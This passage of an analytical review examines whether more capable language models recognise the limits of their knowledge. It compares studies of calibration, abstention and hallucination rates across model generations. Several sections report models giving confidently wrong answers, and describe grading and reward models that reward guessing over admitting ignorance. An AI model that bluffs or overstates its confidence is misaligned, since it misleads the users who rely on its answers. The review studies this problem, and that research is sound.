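Hein and colleagues also demonstrated the point about equal loss in practice, showing that their image classifiers' performance within the field did not determine their confidence outside it. They trained some classifiers in the normal way and others with noise images mixed in, penalising confidence on the noise. The second group classified the original kinds of image about as accurately and stayed confident on them, but was far less confident on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs.

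The theorem is of limited use in the dispute about expert modules, though. It needs inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixels have a maximum brightness and language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It also applies to strong and weak classifiers alike. Most importantly, it concerns inputs far from the training data, whereas a question about a fishing net causes trouble because it is close to questions that the computing expert answers well.

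### From no answer to a wrong answer

The main empirical support for the pessimistic view comes from tests of language models released between 2020 and 2023. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 32 of them: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open project. They ranged from 350 million parameters to at least 176 billion. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions and rearrange information such as timetables. The researchers phrased each task in 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

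Larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers. But avoidance fell faster than correct answers rose, so the share of wrong answers also increased. In GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the hallucination rate rose considerably with the amount of computing used in training.

Nine of the models had versions with and without post-training, which helped to separate its effect from that of scale. The post-trained versions avoided questions much less and gave many more wrong answers. Among models without post-training, the share of wrong answers grew with training compute, so scale mattered too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may reflect developers' aims, since post-training had usually penalised hedging.

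The models also made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, but they rarely declined more of them. They still made mistakes on easy questions too. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used early models for addition, because they failed at sums like 20 + 183. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to trust them, but these models might still fail on 3,913 + 92.

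How much this result reveals about self-knowledge depends on what the study counted as avoidance. Models without post-training mostly "avoided" a question by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which isn't the same as recognising a limit. Models with post-training more often said they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues regard this as progress, but it was too inconsistent to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. The study is therefore good evidence that failures became harder to see, but rather weak evidence that models got worse at recognising them.

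The researchers also asked people to check the models' replies, and the checkers often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could tell were hard. They made this mistake rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Letting people reply "I'm not sure" didn't solve the problem, according to the Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. However, most of the checkers were not experts, and the main results show how their mistakes varied with the difficulty of the question, not with the strength of the model, so those results don't settle whether a more capable model's errors are more convincing, as Mars predicts.

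Errors might also become more likely to go unnoticed simply because people check less. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI is right often enough. They would then miss a larger share of errors even if wrong answers were no more persuasive than before.

By late 2026, the study is out of date, because its newest models are from 2023 and it tested none that reason at length before answering. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the computational linguist Pablo Haya reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did significantly better on the paper's example questions that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, another outside researcher, thought some of the tasks, such as anagrams and additions, were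 unusually hard for language models and not what most people use them for.

Zhou and colleagues had, in a way, already answered this by collecting dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models still failed on easy questions or answered ones beyond their ability. Neither side's examples can show how often this happened. But the tendency to answer questions beyond a model's ability has persisted since the study, as GPT-5's high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows.

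### Do human experts overreach?

Mars borrows the mechanism from human psychology, so it matters whether real expertise makes people overconfident. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) reports a well-known set of experiments that seem at first to suggest it does. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes the first experiment, in which 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the invented terms. Warning people that some terms in a list were fictitious didn't remove the pattern.

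However, these experiments measured how expert people felt, and the link held independently of what they actually knew. In the final experiment, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, others a hard one and the rest none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable, although it hadn't made them experts, and were more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist.

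The same researchers later found that actual expertise has the opposite effect. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) reports, from a combined analysis of 17 studies, that people who know more about a subject are less likely to claim knowledge they don't have, and that this protection is greater among those who think of themselves as experts. The journal's newsletter, OBHDP (2024), calls the protection modest. This is some evidence against the pessimistic view, because an invented financial term is a kind of near-domain input. It uses the field's vocabulary, and a real expert is somewhat better at noticing that something is wrong.

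Feedback seems to matter more than skill alone. Mars accepts that experts' confidence matches their accuracy within their own field, where they quickly learn whether they were right. The match is much worse where feedback comes late or is ambiguous. Mars cites Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts did only slightly better than chance and the more prominent ones did worse than the others.

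Outside their field, experts may simply lose their advantage. Collins's *Expertise and bias* describes an experiment in which medical experts, like students, showed the sunk-cost bias in non-medical scenarios, tending to persist with something because they had already spent money or effort on it. But when valuing baseball cards, professional dealers avoided an inconsistency that affected ordinary people. These results suggest that expertise is narrow. Mars needs a stronger result, in which experts do worse than novices because of what they know.

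Even if more capable human experts were often more confidently wrong, the same might not be true of models. Novices often hesitate because a problem feels unfamiliar, but weak models don't show the same caution. When the early models that Zhou and colleagues tested were wrong, it was often obvious because they produced nonsense, not because they expressed doubt. Human experts may also damage their reputations by admitting ignorance. The closest equivalent for a model is post-training on human ratings, which Mars argues can reward an authoritative tone when the raters don't know enough to spot the error.

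An expert built from a general language model has also learned more broadly than, say, a physicist who moves into finance. Training, like professional experience, gives feedback only on the cases it includes, but developers can choose those cases. They can write thousands of questions close to the model's domain and correct its confident mistakes immediately, which would be very hard to do for a surgeon or a trader.

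## The view that training objectives decide, not capability

Capability may not be the deciding factor if developers can choose which mistakes to correct. On this third view, an expert bluffs or admits ignorance depending on what its training and testing rewarded, and both weak and strong experts can learn either habit. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this view in September 2025. They wrote about hallucination in general language models, so applying their argument to expert modules extends it.

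They argue that text prediction makes some false answers likely, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from saying "I don't know" instead.

### Why text prediction leads to some errors

The first half links producing a true statement to recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random picks from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues proved that

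error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of falsehoods in what the model writes, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. |V| is the number of plausible true statements, which is usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it judges true and the share of the training text those statements make up.

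The factor of two comes from both kinds of mistake the model can make on the test. A falsehood that the model classifies as true makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. True statements that the model classifies as false make up half as large a share of the test as of the training text. A calibrated model must give its low-probability statements about the same total probability as the training text does. Few of those statements are true, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

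Text prediction keeps δ small for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for calibrated confidence. But if a person's birthday wasn't in the training text, a calibrated model may give each date about one chance in 365 and then write one of them. The probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but the reader sees only the date. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this, because the model learns how often writers say it, not when the model itself lacks the answer.

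For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model's hallucination rate after text prediction is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Many birthdays that appear only once therefore suggest that the text omits many others. The exact bound is slightly lower, by about 1 percentage point with a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, plus any miscalibration. Country capitals appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

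Greater capability removes some errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counts letters reliably. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

This half of the argument barely covers misdirected inputs. Kalai and colleagues briefly mention prompts unlike the training data as a separate cause of error. They also exclude questions whose meaning depends on hidden context, such as a question about phones where the user means landlines but the model assumes mobile phones. The question about a net under load is ambiguous in the same way.

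### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The second half applies to any question on which a model is unsure. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Capability changes p but not which choice is better. The same is true of models that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question.

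Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests, and its instructions may lead them to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a factual error.

According to this argument, benchmarks influence training even though they are not training objectives, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score answers during post-training. If reward models favour confidence and detail over accuracy, training pushes a model towards making up detailed answers. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows how much of any model's bluffing it accounts for.

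There is better evidence that a model's caution can vary independently of its knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then asked the questions again, this time telling the models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure.

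| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the original questions, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the added instruction, GPT-5-mini behaved almost exactly like o4-mini. Its knowledge hadn't changed, so its earlier caution can't have come from knowing less.

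That caution also mostly kept GPT-5-mini from answering questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. The instruction raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points but the share it answered correctly by only 6, so only about 9% of the added answers were right. However, the experiment changed the instructions and not the training, so it shows that one model can behave in either way, but not what made it cautious originally.

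### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question and telling the model how the grader will penalise mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect an answer to score:

S = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives:

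(1 − t) × S = p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A target of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of an answer. With a target of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average and the expert should answer. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average and the expert should abstain.

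The rule is the same for weak and strong experts. If an expert's confidence is accurate for each input and it follows the rule with a target of 0.9, fewer than 10% of its answers should be wrong, whatever its capability. A weaker expert would answer fewer questions.

The score depends heavily on that confidence being accurate. With a target of 0.75, the expert described earlier, which reports 90% confidence on near-domain inputs but gets only 27% right, would answer them all and lose an average of 1.92 points per answer. Grading with a penalty would reveal the problem, but the expert would need training on such inputs, or similar enough ones, to correct it.

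Jackson and colleagues' Omniscience Index is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They did not tell the models the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the target stated, because an unstated penalty favors bold models when it is small and cautious models when it is large.

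In the 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit an abstention would earn. All four abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. At credit levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

The same experiments show why developers who rank models by accuracy might reject a useful safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each mistake carried a one-point penalty.

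### Why a small model may find it easier

A small model can sometimes recognize its limits more easily than a large one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori, where a model that knows none of the language can just say it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

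Results from Jackson and colleagues fit this idea. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 81% for GPT-5. Out of 1,000 questions, Haiku would give about 220 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 490. But the two models come from different developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Claude 4.1 Opus came close to GPT-5 in accuracy, at 36%, and had one of the lowest hallucination rates in the test, so greater knowledge doesn't rule out caution.

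The Māori example is also far-domain, because the unfamiliar language is itself a cue that the question is outside the model's knowledge. Near-domain inputs lack that cue, so an expert model that knows nothing about them may be no better at recognizing its limits than one with partial knowledge.

### Inputs that nobody thought to include

Mars belongs partly to this third camp, because it makes the outcome depend on whether training penalises confident answers outside the expert's field. Its pessimism is about scaling without such a penalty. As a remedy, it proposes training a computing expert to show uncertainty on near-domain questions, such as ones about fishing nets, social networks and biological neural networks. Mars accepts that this might reduce performance somewhat inside the field.

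The main objection is that a training objective can reward abstention only on inputs that someone thought to include. The developer who lists fishing nets may not think of safety nets or net income, and the inputs that a router misdirects are often ones nobody foresaw. An ordinary training loss has the same problem, and a heavier penalty doesn't fix it. If near-domain inputs again make up one training example in 10,000 and the penalty is 9 points, the same expert would score 6.3 points more on each of them by learning to abstain, but its average score would rise by only about 0.0006. If those inputs were absent from training, it would gain nothing from learning to abstain on them, whatever the penalty.

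One reply is to make abstention the default, so that developers need to list only what the expert should answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This works because the system can check exactly whether a question is in its database. A neural network has to estimate whether an input is similar enough to those it can handle, and near-domain inputs are the most likely to pass that check by mistake.

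A better reply is that caution may generalise. An expert that learns to hesitate over fishing nets and social networks might also hesitate over safety nets, if its representations distinguish these from computer networks. Capability matters here because a penalty can't teach an expert to treat two kinds of input differently if the expert can't tell them apart. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewarding "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. I am therefore wary of the strongest version of the third view, that capability doesn't matter at all.

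### Where the three views disagree

The hopeful view predicts that recognition of limits improves with capability, and the pessimistic view that it fails to keep up with confidence. The third view predicts large differences between equally capable models with different training. These are the factual questions that divide them:

- Does a more capable model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones better, after allowing for its greater accuracy?
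- When a more capable model lacks an answer, does it decline more often or less often, and is that due to scale or post-training?
- Do stronger models notice near-domain inputs, or only far-domain ones?
- Does specialising a general model in one field weaken its recognition of its limits?
- Does training a model to abstain in some fields make it more cautious in fields that the training left out?
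- As experts improve, do routers, other models and people catch a smaller share of the remaining errors?

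## Do more capable models judge their own answers better?

More accurate chat models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, which tested 14 models post-trained for chat and released up to early 2024, from the small Falcon 7B to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five collections with a single letter, and the researchers used the probability of that letter as the model's confidence.

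Most of the models were overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance with so few models. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues therefore expect this separation to improve as models become more capable, but they don't expect calibration to improve unless developers change post-training.

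Part of the rise in AUROC may come from greater skill at the task, as Liu and colleagues warned. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions, guesses the rest at random, and can always tell which of the two it is doing. Its accuracy is A = k + (1 − k)/4. It can't tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so its AUROC is:

AUROC = 1/2 + k/(2A)

This ideal model would have an AUROC of 0.76 at an accuracy of 40.6% but 0.97 at an accuracy of 86.6%, even though it would be perfectly aware of what it knows in both cases. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing each real model's AUROC gain over chance by the ideal model's gain at the same accuracy. The correction is rough because not all the questions had four options.

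| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 28% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 55% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 61% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 75% |

Within the Llama and GPT families, the more capable models still did clearly better, which is good evidence that self-judgment improves with capability. SOLAR, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral had almost the same accuracy, but their shares ranged from 24% to 61%. Capability can't explain that gap, so differences in training probably do. Mixtral, the only model in the table known to be a mixture of experts, did no better on this measure than the much weaker Llama 2 7B, though one model is little evidence about the design in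 general.

Parameter count correlated less strongly with AUROC than accuracy did, at 0.58 among the 12 models of known size. Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher AUROC than Llama 2 70B, with about a ninth of the parameters. An expert module might therefore get better at ranking its answers without getting larger.

The models were worst at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones on WinoGrande, a collection of sentences written to mislead models about what a pronoun refers to. Their average AUROC there was 0.579, although they answered about as accurately as they did elsewhere. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.777, so a strong enough model can partly overcome the problem.

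Plaut and colleagues also tested the ranking in practice. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence cut-off for each model, then discarded every answer below it. When each wrong answer lost two points, this raised Llama 3 70B's score from 35.2 to 46.5 per 100 questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. The developer of an expert module could do the same, but a cut-off chosen on questions from the expert's field might not work for inputs that a router sends it by mistake.

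### Predicting success before and during a task

An expert's warning is most useful before the work starts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can give one. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks, told them that failure would have serious consequences, and asked for the percentage chance of solving each task in a single attempt. In a separate step, they had the models attempt the tasks.

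Every model overestimated its success rate, though most had an AUROC above chance. The researchers ranked the models within each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell at every step and AUROC tended to rise. However, most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude models may partly have been catching up.

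Barkan and colleagues next tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure. The model could solve about half the tasks, and its earlier attempts and their results stayed in the prompt. All the models kept predicting success on more than half of the tasks. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, not because they chose better ones. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model.

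These contracts were a fairly easy test of self-knowledge. The researchers drew them from tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed, so a model could have done well with only a general sense of which tasks are hard.

The last experiment tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could run up to 70 commands per repair, and after each command it estimated its chance of eventual success. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

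The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that later succeeded, then slowly on those that failed, which closed the early gap between the two. Several Sonnet models ranked their repairs much more accurately when asked to assess the finished work. Most of the OpenAI models' rankings improved as they worked. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

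This gives some support to Mars's suspicion that longer thought can strengthen a mistaken answer, because a model that has done a lot of work on a problem has more material that looks like progress. But the test used ordinary programming repairs rather than near-domain inputs, and its newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested a related skill by having 15 models from early 2025 or earlier sort four exam questions by how hard each model would find them. Large models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did about as well as similar models without reasoning (68.3% against 68.7%), although the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

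The scoring makes that last result hard to interpret. Ezra and colleagues counted a question as harder if the model got it wrong, and broke ties by counting the question whose answer took more tokens as harder. A model that is right 88% of the time will often get all four questions right, and its score then depends only on predicting the lengths of its answers. In the benchmark's other two tests, models predicted their own word associations and refusals, which have little to do with knowing whether an answer is right. Across all three tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50% and the far weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%.

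### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest record of stated confidence across model generations comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a version of calibration error that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, then takes the square root, so that large gaps count for more:

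RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

At the launch, every model had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80%. By late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard was right 54.8% of the time and had an error of 39%. Much of this drop in error comes from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. A model that always claims to be certain has an error of 100% minus its accuracy, so its error falls whenever it learns more answers. The last column below gives this figure for comparison. The o1 and o3 rows come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from Scale Labs.

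| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 8% | 83% | 92% |
| OpenAI o3 | 20% | 34% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only 3 points lower than if it had claimed certainty on every question, so nearly all of its improvement on o1 could come from knowing more. The most accurate model on the leaderboard has an error only 6 points lower than constant certainty would give. The next most accurate, right 46.5% of the time, has an error of 20%, which is 33 points lower than constant certainty would give. Models of similar capability can therefore differ greatly in how well they judge their own answers. Newer models from the same company don't always have lower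 errors either, since GPT-5 Pro's was higher than the older o3's.

A model can also have a low error without being able to tell which of its answers are right. Han and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that kept its answers but replaced its stated confidence with random numbers. For o3, the baseline's error was 36%, not significantly worse than o3's own 34%. Unlike o1, which reported an average confidence of 93%, o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole range. That brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, but there was no clear sign that its more confident answers were more often right.

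The choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence, because the organisers kept only those that several leading models of the time had answered incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made up of those 100, the same model will score zero at 90% confidence and look severely overconfident. The organisers didn't use later models to select questions, which may account for some of the fall in error since the launch.

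Faulty answer keys also add to the calibration error, because some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting the exam raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40% to 48% and lowered its calibration error from 56% to 49%. On just the questions that were corrected, the error fell from 74% to 45%. But even on the corrected exam, the model's error was close to the roughly 52% it would have had if it had claimed complete certainty on every question, so faulty keys don't explain most of its overconfidence.

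### Stated confidence in the models of 2026

On questions that nobody selected for defeating models, size does seem to help. The evidence comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, who put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The questions covered calculations, physical puzzles, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They graded the stated confidence with the Brier score:

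Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (confᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a lower score is better. Within each generation, the larger model scored better. Claude Opus models beat the Claude Sonnet models released with them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 against 0.367 for the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Newer models did not always score better, since Flash-Lite was one of the newest tested and had the worst score.

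The Brier score rewards calibration, discrimination and accuracy together, so when a larger model scores better, it is hard to tell which of the three improved. A model with accuracy A that always reports a confidence of A is perfectly calibrated and scores A(1 − A), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a score above 0.1875 as a sign of poor calibration, but a fairly accurate model can score above that and still be perfectly calibrated.

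The same formula gives a fairer comparison with the volunteer who also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 that a constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103, only 28% below the 0.143 that a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored. Their scores were nearly equal, but the volunteer's confidence contained more information about which answers were right.

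More recent tests are narrower. In an audit of question-answering models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026). OpenAI's model reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried in other material. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong. This shows that frontier models can still report confidence that is useless on unfamiliar work, though one unusual task can't show how models behave in general.

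### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a model's confidence. They can use the probability of the answer's tokens, a confidence score the model writes in its output, the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct, called P(True), or the agreement between many sampled answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures on science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

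Only agreement between samples was well calibrated on long answers. The confidence numbers that models stated clustered at a few high values and had almost no relation to accuracy, though some reasoning models did slightly better. P(True), which had worked well for Kadavath and colleagues on models before post-training, gave nearly every answer a score close to 100%. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect agreement score. Measuring agreement also takes more computation, since the researchers had to sample ten responses to each prompt.

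Xia and colleagues' results show that the choice of signal also affects discrimination. They averaged over 11 models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.80 for P(True). This may help explain why Plaut and colleagues, who used token probabilities, found a strong link with capability, while Barkan and colleagues, who asked models to state their confidence as a number, mostly didn't. The two studies also differ in their tasks and in whether the model had answered before its confidence was measured, so the signal may not be the whole explanation.

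Post-training also affects calibration. Müller and colleagues found that it pushed token probabilities towards 0 and 100% in most model families, though not in Mistral's. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options as they reasoned, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and were calibrated about as well as before post-training, or better. These differences varied by developer, not by model size or design. This supports the view that training objectives determine calibration, but developers don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell which step was responsible.

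Müller and colleagues go further and argue, based on calibration, that such extreme probabilities no longer contain information that a later correction could recover. Plaut and colleagues measured AUROC directly, and their results suggest otherwise, at least for short answers. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% fall in the same bin of a calibration chart, but the difference between them still raises AUROC if the right answers tend to have the higher one.

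The same model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Han and colleagues found that o3 was right 97% of the time on simple school mathematics but reported an average confidence of 84%, whereas it was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam. Its confidence was lower on the harder questions, but its accuracy fell by far more. A comparison on easy questions will therefore make a model that tends to report high confidence look well calibrated, while one on hard questions will favour a model that tends to report low confidence.

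Small changes to the prompt also affect how models judge their answers. When Han and colleagues asked for a reason along with the confidence score, o3's calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 24% to 9%, although it never gave the reason. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were up to about 20% more confident, and less well calibrated, when the same kind of answer was presented as their own rather than the user's. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write problems they were sure they could solve, then changed the terms, the numbers and the language of the instructions. GPT-4o judged 79% of the altered problems to be beyond its ability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur attribute this to memorised solutions, but some of the changes may simply have made the problems harder or less clear.

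Confidence should stay the same when only the wording of a prompt or an answer changes, and it should change when the answer's meaning does. Xia and colleagues tested this more systematically for ten ways of estimating confidence, on models with up to 123 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better, but not consistently across methods and model families. Most methods kept confidence stable when the wording changed but adjusted it poorly when the meaning changed. If an expert module behaves the same way, its confidence may hardly differ between an answer about fishing nets and one about computer networks, even though at most one fits the question.

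## Do more capable models decline the questions they cannot answer?

Through 2025, models that knew more did not reliably decline more of the questions they couldn't answer. Some models from late 2026 decline far more of them, but the improvement came in jumps between releases, which suggests that developers changed something other than the models' knowledge.

The longest record comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson and colleagues built at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. The models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt names the topic and invites them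 to say when they don't know the answer.

Naming the topic makes this test easier than a misdirected question would be, because a computing expert that receives a question about fishing nets gets no label identifying the topic. The hallucination rate measures how well a model follows the instruction to admit ignorance as well as how well it recognises its limits.

### Size and caution at the launch

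In the first results, from November 2025, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers instead of declining far less often than GPT-5, with a hallucination rate of 26% against 81%. But its answers were no more reliable. Excluding partial answers, about 42% were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. Haiku still showed some recognition of its limits. A model that chose at random which questions to answer would have needed to know 42% of the whole set to match Haiku's accuracy, and no model tested knew that much.

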